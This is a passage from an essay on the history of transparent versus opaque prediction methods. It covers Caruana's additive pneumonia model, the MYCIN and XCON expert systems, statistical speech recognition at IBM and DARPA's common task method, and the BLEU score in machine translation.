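In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the project's other data set, which covered 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. The original team had tried eight methods on it and found error rates within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues calculated that they would need, on average, about 450,000 patients to show a statistically significant difference between logistic regression and another method. One of their models used nine of the 46 facts about each patient and was simple enough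 to turn into a paper form, while the neural network used all 46 and about 600 weights.

Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalized additive model and then allowed it some pairs of inputs as well as single ones:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which the model can add effects. β₀ is the baseline log-odds. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the log-odds. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts and appears as a coloured grid. For example, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The algorithm kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

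The researchers tested the same methods on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

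Boosted trees are an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the one from the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which puts it roughly level with the additive model with pairs.

These results support Rudin, although the hospital-return model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study in full. The researchers instead showed the few terms that most affected a particular patient's prediction. A doctor can follow one prediction this way, but can't check the whole model for another rule like the one about asthma.

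The pneumonia model has only 56 terms. It also learned the asthma rule, but a doctor can correct this in a moment by deleting or redrawing the asthma curve. An average patient scores about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death, and being 86 years old adds about 0.35. Suppose asthma subtracts 0.2. An 86-year-old with asthma who is otherwise average then scores −2.2 + 0.35 − 0.2 = −2.05, a risk of 11.4%. Deleting the asthma curve raises the score to −1.85 and the risk to 13.6%. Redrawing it so that asthma adds 0.3 raises the score to −1.55 and the risk to 17.5%. Neither edit changes the other curves. Each curve averages zero across all the patients, so deleting one also leaves the average score unchanged.

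She can't work out from the records how far to raise the curve, because they don't show what happens to people with asthma who go without prompt care. Her corrected model will probably also do slightly worse on the test set, where the asthma rule is true, so someone who chose models by AUC alone would go back to the uncorrected one. But Caruana points out that the original curve is the right one for an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under normal care.

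The curves also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appearing to lower the risk, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The rule program of the 1990s had missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, so a team that fixed only the asthma problem in the network might have put other patients in danger. Readers can still misinterpret the curves, which describe correlations and can change shape when someone adds or removes another input.

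### What a small gain is worth

Rudin argues for simple models that are about as accurate as the best ones, but in some settings a small difference in accuracy matters a great deal. Cooper and colleagues made this point in 2005 about pneumonia. American emergency departments saw about 1.26 million cases a year. Doctors had admitted 59.2% of the test patients, while the network recommended admitting 42.6%. The researchers estimated that if all hospitals followed its recommendations, they would save almost $1.5 billion a year, or $89 million for each percentage-point drop in the admission rate. With this much money involved, one more percentage point of accuracy may justify using a less transparent model.

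The estimate doesn't show that the network was worth it. It compares the network with doctors, and the 35 rules might have saved nearly as much. The network would have sent home 394 patients, 132 of whom had been treated in hospital, and the estimate assumes that they would have done as well at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. But the general point is right, and a hospital that accepts a one-point tolerance should explain why a point doesn't matter.

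Rudin's examples may also favour her side, since Brad Efron's warning to Breiman about favourable examples applies equally to researchers who specialise in readable models. But some of the evidence comes from other researchers. *Predicting mortality after coronary artery bypass surgery* (Tu, Weinstein and McNeil, 1998) compared a neural network with a simple regression and found AUCs of 0.78 and 0.77, which were not significantly different.

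In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, in *Nature*. They had trained it in advance on millions of artificial tables so that it could make predictions from a new table in seconds. On data sets of up to 10,000 rows, it did better on average than boosted trees and other strong methods that had been tuned for hours. Rudin's statement that neural networks can't improve on other methods for noisy tables therefore looks too strong. But an average over many data sets doesn't show how much a hospital would gain over a carefully fitted additive model on noisy records like the pneumonia data, so her narrower claim that the gain on such problems is usually small still stands for now.

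Rudin concedes that readable models often take more computing and expertise to build, and that many organisations have nobody who can build them. That gives a company a reason to choose an opaque model even when it is no more accurate. She suggested banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report the accuracy of the readable alternatives. The milder rule is the better place to start, because a regulator would need those figures to enforce the ban.

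## The view that the older methods were not transparent either: expert systems

Breiman and Rudin disagreed about whether readable models are less accurate, but both assumed that some models were readable. A more sceptical view is that the methods engineers gave up were never as transparent as people remember. Much of the evidence comes from expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. Companies invested heavily in expert systems in the 1980s, and by the mid-1990s most AI researchers had turned to other methods.

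### Asking MYCIN "why" and "how"

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give this rule as an example:

- If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test)
- and it is shaped like a sphere,
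- then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

MYCIN used a method that programmers call *backward chaining*. It started from the question it had to answer, such as the identity of an organism, and looked up the rules whose conclusions could help answer it. Each condition in those rules became a new question, which might lead to further rules. When the program needed a fact that no rule could supply, it asked the doctor.

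In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY. The program displayed its current goal, which was to find the organism's category, and three conditions it had already established: the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under Rule 37, these conditions and an infection caught outside hospital would together give strong evidence (0.8) that the organism was one of the enterobacteria, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY brought up the next rule in the chain, which used the category to identify the organism. The doctor could also type HOW to see how MYCIN had established a condition. For the organism's ability to grow with or without oxygen, MYCIN cited Rule 27. For the dye test that showed it was gram-negative, MYCIN showed that the doctor had supplied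 the result in answer to question 11.

These explanations required little extra software. The programmers wrote every rule with a library of 60 basic functions, each of which had a fill-in-the-blank English template. MYCIN also recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, so it could answer WHY or HOW by finding the right entry and printing the rule in English. Its explanations showed the steps that had actually led to its advice, whereas an after-the-fact explanation of a neural network may misdescribe what the network did.

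### What physicians wanted

MYCIN's designers thought doctors would reject advice that came without reasons, and a survey gave them some support. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians in 1980 to rate 15 possible requirements for a medical advice program on a scale from −2 to +2. The physicians rated the program's ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis second lowest, at −0.45.

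This doesn't show that the physicians would have accepted more errors in exchange for explanations. The survey question was whether a program should *never* be wrong, a standard nobody expects a human consultant to meet either. The physicians were also a friendly sample, since more than half had signed up for a course on medical computing and the others worked at Stanford or were affiliated with it.

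MYCIN's explanations did not get it into hospitals either. The team had intended to test it on the wards but never did, and in 1978 it retired the infection rules, although they had performed very well in evaluations. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the team's own review, attributes this to what the team unexpectedly learned about introducing such a program into clinical practice.

### The tetracycline rule

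William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and was soon puzzled by one of its simplest rules: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalled that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. He set out the missing reasoning in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of an article from 1983:

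1. Tetracycline builds up in a child's growing bones.
2. It permanently discolours the teeth.
3. People don't want black teeth.
4. The doctor should therefore choose another drug.

The rule contains only the child's age and the conclusion. MYCIN could display the rule, but it couldn't explain why age was relevant. The omission matters most when a doctor has good reason to break the rule. A doctor who knows that the rule protects teeth can still decide to prescribe tetracycline when the infection might kill the child, but a program that has only the rule can't compare the two dangers.

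Clancey discovered how much was missing when he built GUIDON, a program that was supposed to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The rules also left out the strategy behind the questions. One of them, Rule 535, links alcoholism to certain causes of meningitis, and it has five conditions:

- the infection is meningitis
- there is only circumstantial evidence about its cause
- it is bacterial
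- the patient is over 17
- the patient is an alcoholic.

Only the last condition in Rule 535 is evidence about the organism. The first three define the situation in which the rule applies, and their order determines what MYCIN investigates first. The fourth prevents MYCIN from asking whether a child drinks. The rule doesn't mark these differences. MYCIN also considered alcoholism before steroids, which appear in Rule 543, for no medical reason. It tried rules in numerical order, and someone had entered Rule 535 first.

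The numbers attached to the rules were harder still to interpret. The designers had intended each one to measure how far the evidence raised the probability of a conclusion, as a share of the distance left to certainty:

(probability with the evidence − probability without it) / (1 − probability without it)

If the evidence raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the result is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. In practice, the specialists also allowed for how important it was to treat the organism. A value of 0.4 might therefore mean that an organism was fairly likely, or that it was unlikely but too dangerous to ignore. MYCIN combined two favourable numbers, a and b, as a + b(1 − a), and it stopped pursuing any possibility that scored 0.2 or less. Two rules worth 0.1 each give 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, just below the cut-off. The rule writers sometimes chose their numbers with this cut-off in mind, so a number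 could reflect how the program worked as well as medical opinion. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that the team was wrong in how it tried to justify the numbers by probability theory.

Even so, these gaps differ from the opacity of a neural network. A doctor who knows what tetracycline does to teeth can read the rule and judge whether it is right, but medical knowledge would not help her judge a single weight in a network. The reasons missing from the program were in the textbooks. Physicians also leave them out of their own thinking. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't.

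The rules did less well on the last part of the definition of transparency, that a competent person can correct the method. Clancey (1982) reported in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that people who hadn't written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to modify. When he reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the original writers to work out what they had meant.

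### XCON's 6,200 rules

Unlike MYCIN, which was a research project, XCON did a job that Digital Equipment Corporation depended on. Digital let customers assemble their own computers from hundreds of components, so almost every order was unique. Some orders left out essential parts or combined parts that didn't work together. Digital had tried several times to automate the checking with conventional programs and failed. At the end of 1978 it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote XCON, an expert system that corrected the orders and drew diagrams of where every part should go.

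Each rule is readable to someone who knows the hardware. For example, if XCON is fitting circuit boards into a cabinet, the next board connects terminals, and there are enough free slots for it, one rule makes XCON check whether the cabinet has panel space for the board. McDermott's first version had about 250 such rules, and within months it had 750. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes a test that was then run on 50 orders. Six experts spent about an hour on each of most of these orders and found 12 mistakes, ten of which concerned details that Digital's human configurers didn't even work out.

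According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, reached 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. But it kept growing, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) put it at 6,200 rules. About half of them changed each year, or about 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change.

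How XCON chose between rules helps explain the difficulty. When two rules fitted the same situation, and one had all the other's conditions plus more, XCON used the more detailed one. An engineer could therefore deal with an exception by adding a rule, without changing the old ones. But the new rule might stop an old one from running in some situations, and nobody could tell this by reading the old rule alone. McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, so a careful reader could check one group at a time, but this took longer as the groups grew.

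Stephen Polit, who worked at Digital, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. In *R1 And Beyond*, he writes that the company's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. Digital later trained people for this work with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

Digital responded by developing RIME, a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier, and starting to rewrite XCON in it. A learned model would have been a poor substitute at the time, because many of the changes to XCON came from new products. A company launching a component has no past orders to learn from, but its engineers know where the component fits.

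### Correcting a rule base line by line

Supporters of rules can reply that people can inspect and correct even a tangled rule base one line at a time. XCON's test supports this, since all 12 mistakes were easy to fix. After each batch of ten orders, McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the rules and component descriptions and reran the failed orders. In MYCIN, a new rule took effect as soon as someone entered it. In the pneumonia study of the 1990s, doctors could question the dangerous asthma rule because a program had printed it.

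The reply is right about finding faults. The record of a run shows which rule produced a bad result, and a specialist can say what is wrong with that rule. The reply is weaker on whether a repair is safe. Clancey wrote that programmers at first thought anyone could change one rule independently of the others, but that his group came to see a set of rules as something people must design and maintain as a whole. When thousands of rules interact, the practical way to check a correction is to rerun many old cases, as the bank's engineer must also do after changing a weight in the neural network. Engineers who maintained hand-written collision-avoidance logic for aircraft had similar trouble.

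As a rule base grows, its owners rely less on reading the rules and more on testing the system. They still have an advantage over the owners of a neural network, because they know where to make a repair.

### Why expert systems declined

Extracting rules was slow because specialists had to put their knowledge into words. INTERNIST-1, which covered about 600 diseases, took 15 years to develop and drew on the experience of one physician, Jack Myers, according to *The Computer and Clinical Decision Support* (1990). Some skills can't be put into words at all. At a reunion of expert-system builders, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Denny Brown gave the example of people who sort day-old chicks by sex. They can't explain how they do it, so they train beginners by telling them whether each guess is right. A machine-learning model can learn the same way, but interviewing the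 sorters would produce no rules for an expert system.

The builders of expert systems seldom had enough examples to use machine learning, so they hadn't rejected it for the sake of transparency. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, recalled a program with 400 rules about lung disease that drew on roughly 215 cases, each with a doctor's explanation. He compared such packaged expertise to a gold bar and modern training examples to "gold dust", of which a developer needs 100,000 grains. Once companies had enough examples and the computers to process them, interviewing specialists looked expensive.

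XCON is the best evidence that expert systems were expensive to update, but it also shows that a company could consider the expense worthwhile. Learned models such as Fair, Isaac's credit scorecards need regular updating too, but Fair, Isaac could refit its scorecards to new records, while Digital's staff had to revise XCON's rules by hand.

Expert systems were brittle, meaning they could fail badly just outside the area their rules covered. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that such programs usually contained ready-made tactics, not first principles, and often had no statement of where their knowledge ended. Clancey describes a form of meningitis that unexpectedly appeared around San Francisco. Patients normally caught it by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds had carried the organism to them. A human expert could work this out from how the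 disease spreads, but MYCIN had only its rules. Brittleness was a good reason to be disappointed in expert systems but a poor reason to switch to neural networks, since the bank's network would also produce a confident score for an applicant unlike anyone in its data.

*The hardware market.* In the 1980s many developers bought Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the programming language Lisp. The market for them collapsed around 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers became good enough to do the same work. The collapse ruined several suppliers and frightened investors, but it can't have been a fundamental problem for expert systems, because cheaper hardware should, if anything, have helped them. Polit notes that researchers had produced most of AI's early successes on Digital's general-purpose computers.

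Better results from probabilistic methods mattered most in research. Judea Pearl's 1988 book on reasoning with probabilities gave the field a sounder way to handle uncertainty than the numbers MYCIN used, and leading researchers adopted it within a few years. In language processing, statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules by about 1992.

Businesses had less reason to switch. *Between the Booms*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how startups lost their funding and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. Companies still automated decisions with written rules, but now called them "business logic". At the 2018 reunion, Reid Smith said that people had stopped talking about expert systems because the technique was no longer innovative, just as nobody mentions writing a program in Fortran.

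The hardware collapse and the end of the hype therefore explain the decline of the expert systems industry better than they explain what happened to written rules. Engineers kept using written rules where people could state them and needed to change them deliberately. Where examples were plentiful and specialists couldn't say what they knew, engineers moved towards learned models, both because of the cost of extracting rules and because statistical methods gave better results.

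### Readable and opaque successors

Some of those learned models were as readable as the rules they replaced. For example, an algorithm can build a decision tree without anyone interviewing a specialist, but a specialist can still check it.

Pearl's *Bayesian networks* were clearer than MYCIN in one respect, because their numbers were probabilities, while MYCIN's mixed probability and importance. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows link causes to effects, or other facts that depend on each other, with a table of probabilities for each link. Suppose 10 out of 100 patients have a bacterial infection. A blood test is positive for 9 of them (90%) and for 18 of the other 90 (20%). A patient with a positive test therefore has a 9/27, or 33%, chance of being infected. A hospital can check each of these figures against its records, which it couldn't do with MYCIN's numbers.

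The MYCIN team had considered using probabilities but couldn't get specialists to supply enough of them. In the worst case, one infection and ten yes-or-no findings can occur in 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, and a complete table needs 2,047 separate probabilities. If each finding depends only on whether the patient is infected, a Bayesian network needs just 21: one for the infection and two for each finding. Specialists can draw the network's arrows, and the program can justify an answer by showing the chain of links behind it. This was an improvement on earlier medical programs based on probability, which Clancey says doctors found hard to understand because the programs weren't designed to follow an expert's reasoning. A network with hundreds of links may still be too large for anyone to follow as a whole.

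Other successors were opaque. The Communications of the ACM column contrasts Pearl's networks with models trained on huge collections of data, which can't provide such a chain. Neural networks are among these models. They had a commercial success in 1996, when NCR built Bell Labs' digit-reading technology into its cheque-reading machines, but they remained marginal until the 2010s. The leading AI textbook of 1995 gave them one of its 27 chapters and emphasized probabilistic methods. So for about two decades between expert systems and the dominance of neural networks, much of the field's work was on models that people could read.

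Regulators seem to have played no part in the shift. None of these histories and recollections mentions a regulator that required or discouraged expert systems, or ordered anyone to return to them. Digital did not need permission to change how it configured computers, and MYCIN's team retired its infection rules decades before American rules on medical decision software included a test of whether a doctor could review the basis for a recommendation.

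## Speech recognition and translation: accuracy or the scoring system?

People can recognize speech but can't put into words how they do it. English speakers easily tell "bill" from "pill", but nobody can write rules for this that work for every voice in every room. In the early 1970s most researchers were still trying to program knowledge of language into machines by hand. Over the next two decades they turned to statistics from recordings and text, and machine translation researchers later did the same.

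The engineers involved mostly say that statistical methods worked better. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) attributes the field's progress mainly to the statistical approach and the data and computing power behind it. Historians pay more attention to who funded the work and what those funders measured. *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)* (Jones, 2018) traces the preference for prediction over understanding to laboratories that American military and intelligence agencies supported after the Second World War. Researchers there wanted programs that could find tanks in reconnaissance photographs, and cared little whether the programs explained anything.

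Jones writes about statistics and pattern recognition in general. Xiaochang Li's book *Divination Engines* (2026) makes a similar case about language. According to a review by Green (2026), Li argues that statistical language processing had an advantage because it produced "the type of systems that could be tested most effectively", not simply because those systems were the most effective.

Both accounts could be true. Jones himself calls the gains in prediction "massive". Choosing between them requires finding out whether the older methods did anything well that the tests did not measure.

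### Pierce's letter and the defence programme

In 1969 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, published a letter attacking the whole field of speech recognition. He argued that people hear much less than they think and guess the rest. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises his example of a noisy train, where a native speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine couldn't take general dictation without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

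He also complained that researchers were learning nothing solid from their work. *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019) quotes his description of the field as an "artful deceit" by "untrustworthy engineers". Bell Labs stopped its speech research for several years.

The US defence research agency, now called DARPA, made the opposite decision. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran its computing office, started a programme in speech understanding against the advice of a committee that Pierce chaired. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts the budget at $3 million a year for five years. Roberts wanted a system that had a 10,000-word vocabulary and worked for any speaker. His advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, a quiet room, a few speakers and a single subject.

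Most of the teams tried to supply the linguistic knowledge that Pierce thought machines lacked. Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, divided the job among separate programs for syllables, words, grammar and so on. Each program posted its guesses to a shared database, the "blackboard", where the others could build on them. If one program proposed both "till" and "tell", and another proposed both "rings" and "brings", the grammar program could favour the combinations that made a permissible sentence. An engineer could inspect the blackboard to see which guesses had led to the answer.

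### Which system was best?

Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reproduce the final results from 1976:

| System | Sentences misunderstood | Words that could come next, on average | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 33 | 184 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 33 or 46 | 22 |
| HWIM | 56% | 196 | 124 |
| SDC | 76% | 105 | 54 |

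HWIM and SDC had very poor figures, but their tasks were also harder. At each point in a sentence, HWIM had to choose among about six times as many words as Harpy did. Hearsay-II's 9% amounts to two sentences out of 22.

Only Harpy and Hearsay-II, both from Carnegie Mellon, were given the same test. Harpy's engineers compiled the written grammar and pronunciations into a single network of 15,000 points, in which every path was a permissible sentence. The program compared the recording with many paths at once and dropped any that matched it much less well than the best one did. Erman and his co-authors had worked on Hearsay-II, but they accepted that Harpy was faster and more accurate. They thought Harpy did better because it could search more possibilities, had better rules for how sounds change where words meet, and needed little enough computing that its developers could debug it more thoroughly.

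Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, instead said in his 2009 lecture *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that the best system was "clearly" Dragon, which James and Janet Baker had built as students at Carnegie Mellon. Dragon relied on probabilities and contained no grammar rules. Jelinek classed Harpy with the systems that used templates and hand-written rules. But James Baker, writing with Huang and Reddy, grouped Dragon with Harpy because both searched for the best overall path through one large model.

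The 1976 comparison does not include Dragon, so its scores cannot show which system was the most accurate. Harpy has the best-documented result, and the people who vouched for it had built its rival, whereas Jelinek was defending the method that had made his name. If Harpy was the most accurate, engineers in 1976 could not have improved accuracy by giving up hand-written knowledge of language, because Harpy used a grammar and pronunciations that people had written.

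Researchers disagreed about how to measure the difficulty of a task. Jelinek called the average number of possible next words a "false measure" because it ignores how likely each word is. IBM preferred *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would make the task as hard. If 33 words could come next but one of them does so 95% of the time, the choice is much easier than one among 33 equally likely words. By Jelinek's calculation, the defence programme's grammar had a perplexity of 2, while IBM's had 7.

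DARPA ended the programme in 1976 without funding the planned second stage. The managers and researchers hadn't settled the details of the tests at the start. Some of them believed the programme had failed, even though Harpy had met the target of misunderstanding fewer than 10% of sentences.

### How IBM's recogniser chose its words

IBM had set up its own speech group in 1972. Jelinek recalled that the company feared computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot of computing. Li emphasizes this commercial motive, and it helps explain why IBM was willing to pay for methods that needed so much calculation, but it doesn't explain why they worked.

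Jelinek had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. His group treated the speaker's words as a message that the voice and the microphone had garbled. Given a recording A, the recogniser looked for the string of words W that was most probable:

Ŵ = arg max P(W|A) = arg max P(A|W) P(W)

"Arg max" means "the W that makes this as large as possible", and Ŵ is the recogniser's answer. P(A|W) is the probability that someone who said W would produce the recorded sounds, and P(W) is the probability that anyone would say W at all. By Bayes' rule, P(W|A) equals P(A|W)P(W) divided by P(A). The recogniser does not need to compute P(A), because it is the same for every W.

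To estimate P(A|W), IBM's software turned each hundredth of a second of sound into one of 200 symbols. It represented each word as a chain of states, which corresponded roughly to the word's successive sounds. Each state produced some symbols more often than others. This is called a *hidden Markov model* because the software has access only to the symbols, not the states. The team estimated the model's probabilities from recordings.

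The other half of the formula, P(W), was harder once the group moved from artificial sentences to real office letters in about 1978. The researchers couldn't count how often people say each possible sentence, because most sentences are new. They therefore pretended that each word depends only on the two before it. A sequence of three words is a *trigram*, and the probability of a four-word sentence becomes:

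P(w₁, w₂) × P(w₃|w₁, w₂) × P(w₄|w₂, w₃)

Suppose someone dictates "please send the bill" but pronounces the last word badly, so that it sounds slightly more like "pill". With invented probabilities, much larger than real ones, the calculation might look like this:

| | please send the bill | please send the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the sound | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| First two words | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
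| "the" after "please send" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Last word after "send the" | 0.004 | 0.0001 |
| Product | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The sound fits "pill" better than "bill" by 3 to 2, but "bill" is 40 times as likely as "pill" to follow "send the". The recogniser therefore scores "bill" about 27 times as high and chooses it. It would make the same choice if a doctor had asked for the pill.

A plain count would make this worse, because if "send the pill" never occurred in the training text, its probability would be zero and the recogniser could never output it. IBM therefore used a weighted average of three frequencies. The weights might be 0.6 for the trigram frequency ("pill" after "send the"), 0.3 for the frequency of "pill" after "the", and 0.1 for its frequency among all words. If these frequencies are 0, 0.0003 and 0.0001, the result is 0 + 0.00009 + 0.00001 = 0.0001, the figure in the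 table.

An engineer could look up any number in the trigram table, see what it meant and change it. But IBM's 5,000-word vocabulary allowed 125 billion possible trigrams, or three-word sequences, and none of the numbers showed why a sequence was common or rare. The table might show that "send the bill" was common, but not that a bill is a request for money. Trigrams were an early step in speech recognition's gradual loss of transparency.

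### What happened to the linguists

Jelinek is famous for attributing his group's success to firing the linguists. In his lecture he gave a milder account, in which IBM lent the group three linguists, who later went back to their own department. One of them, Stan Petrick, never made the "little grammar" he had promised.

The group also kept trying to use grammar. Its members disliked their crude trigrams and felt "sure" that grammar would do better. They tried adding parts of speech to the model, which didn't help. In 1987 they commissioned the University of Lancaster to mark up the structure of English sentences by hand, so that a program could learn grammar from examples. They also predicted words with decision trees. This improved the results, but Jelinek thought the gain didn't justify the extra complexity, especially once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text.

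This is good evidence for the engineers' account, because the researchers had expected grammar to do better. But they tested whether grammar helped a machine predict words. Grammar might have been more useful for a task like working out who owed money to whom.

Green reports Li's argument that IBM adopted its statistical methods first and that the methods then "helped to drive the demand for data at scale", rather than spreading because text was already plentiful. This argument also has some force, since computers could read very little text in the 1970s. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science gives the group's motto as "There's no data like more data."

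Jelinek's recollections support this. In 1987 he asked DARPA to pay for a large American collection of language data, and his request led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. A young researcher in the 1990s could therefore get the raw material for a statistical system from an organisation set up to supply it, while anyone who preferred hand-written rules still had to write them.

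Software buyers could judge speech recognition independently of DARPA, by checking whether a program typed what they said. The Bakers founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and in 1997 released a program that took continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM released a competitor within weeks, and together the two companies sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year. Huang and colleagues say that Dragon succeeded less because of a lower error rate than because its simplified algorithms could keep up with a speaker on an ordinary desktop computer.

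### The common task method

DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984. To avoid another argument about the results, its managers now agreed the tests with the researchers in advance. The arrangement became known as the *common task method*:

1. The funder and the researchers choose a task and a formula for scoring it.
2. Every team receives the same training data.
3. The organiser keeps the test data sealed until the teams have finished their systems.
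4. Every team runs the same test, and the organiser compares the scores.

This dealt with Pierce's complaint that the field had no proper experiments. A team could no longer impress a funder with a well-rehearsed demonstration. According to the National Academies, AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI joined the annual tests, and successful techniques spread quickly to all participants. The report adds that the method may have narrowed the range of approaches people tried.

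For speech, the main score was the *word error rate*:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Suppose a doctor says "do not give penicillin". A transcript that reads "do give penicillin" has an error rate of 25%, because one of the four words is missing. "Please do not give any penicillin" is a safer transcript, but its error rate is 50% because it adds two words.

The 1976 tests had scored meaning, so an answer counted as correct if the system produced the right database query, even if it had misheard a word. In a slightly later test, Hearsay-II got some of the wording wrong in 19% of sentences but misunderstood only 9%. Researchers could score meaning because each system dealt with a narrow subject and a limited set of queries. Nobody had a comparable way to score the meaning of an arbitrary office letter, so scoring the words was a reasonable choice, but it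 gave teams little reason to work on understanding.

The common task method also favoured statistical systems more directly, because an algorithm can adjust thousands of probabilities to fit the training data, while someone who writes rules has to work out each improvement by hand. Teams also got no credit in the scores for knowing why their systems worked. Jean-Yves Antoine, a French researcher in language processing, complains in *Evaluation of NLP systems* that most such competitions favour immediate results and give no deep explanation of why a system succeeds or fails.

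But IBM had chosen statistical methods in 1972 and the Bakers by 1975, about a decade before the annual tests began, so the scoring system can't explain their choice. It better explains how these methods later took over the study of written language, where they had far fewer supporters.

### Translation by people who didn't speak French

In 1987 Jelinek's group applied the same formula to translation. To translate a French sentence F, the program looked for the English sentence E that made P(F|E)P(E) as large as possible, as if F were a garbled version of an English original. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) describes how the group's system learned its probabilities from pairs of French and English sentences. Many came from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. If "chien" often appears in sentences whose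 English versions contain "dog", the program raises the probability that one translates the other.

None of the researchers spoke French when they started. They submitted their first results to COLING, a major computational linguistics conference, and received a rejection in March 1988. The anonymous reviewer wrote that by 1950 everyone had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science."

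The part of the review that Jelinek published doesn't discuss how well the program translated. The reviewer was mainly concerned with what counted as a contribution to linguistics. Li explains that translation caused more offence than speech recognition because linguists could regard the recognition of sounds as engineering, but their discipline had begun with the problem of translation.

DARPA then ran tests of translation systems in which people judged the output on two scales from 0 to 1. *Fluency* measured how well the English read, and *adequacy* measured how much of the original meaning it conveyed. In 1993 the statistical system Candide translated French into slightly more fluent English than SYSTRAN, a commercial rule-based system developed over decades, but conveyed less of the meaning. Candide scored 0.58 for fluency and 0.67 for adequacy, while SYSTRAN scored 0.54 and 0.74.

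These results count against the simple version of the engineers' account, since a reader who needed the facts would have done better with the rule-based system. They also show that a common task can take meaning into account. But Candide was catching up, trailing SYSTRAN by 0.07 on adequacy, down from 0.11 the year before. Professional translators who used it took about five-eighths of the usual time, and their English was as fluent as that of people working alone. Researchers had good reason to pursue the statistical method before it had overtaken the rule-based one, though two of the group's leaders left for a hedge fund in 1993.

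### Google changes its method twice

Google launched its translation service in 2006 with a statistical system for Arabic and SYSTRAN's rules for most other languages. In 2007 it replaced those rules with its own statistical system, built on the phrase tables that Halevy and colleagues later described.

The gains looked enormous in a 2005 US government test of translation from Arabic into English, where Google scored 0.51 and SYSTRAN scored 0.11. The score, called BLEU, measures how many short sequences of words in a translation also appear in human translations of the same text. It is automatic and costs little to run, but a correct translation that uses different words gets a low score.

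Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, showed that this could distort comparisons between methods. They asked people to judge translations from French, and found that BLEU greatly underrated SYSTRAN compared with statistical systems. A statistical system trained on parliamentary speeches learns the phrases parliamentary translators favour, and gets a higher BLEU score for repeating them. This is the strongest evidence for Li's view, because it shows that researchers were using a score that overstated the advantage of the systems they preferred. The distortion is unlikely to account for the whole difference between 0.51 and 0.11, but it means the ratio can't be read as a measure of quality.

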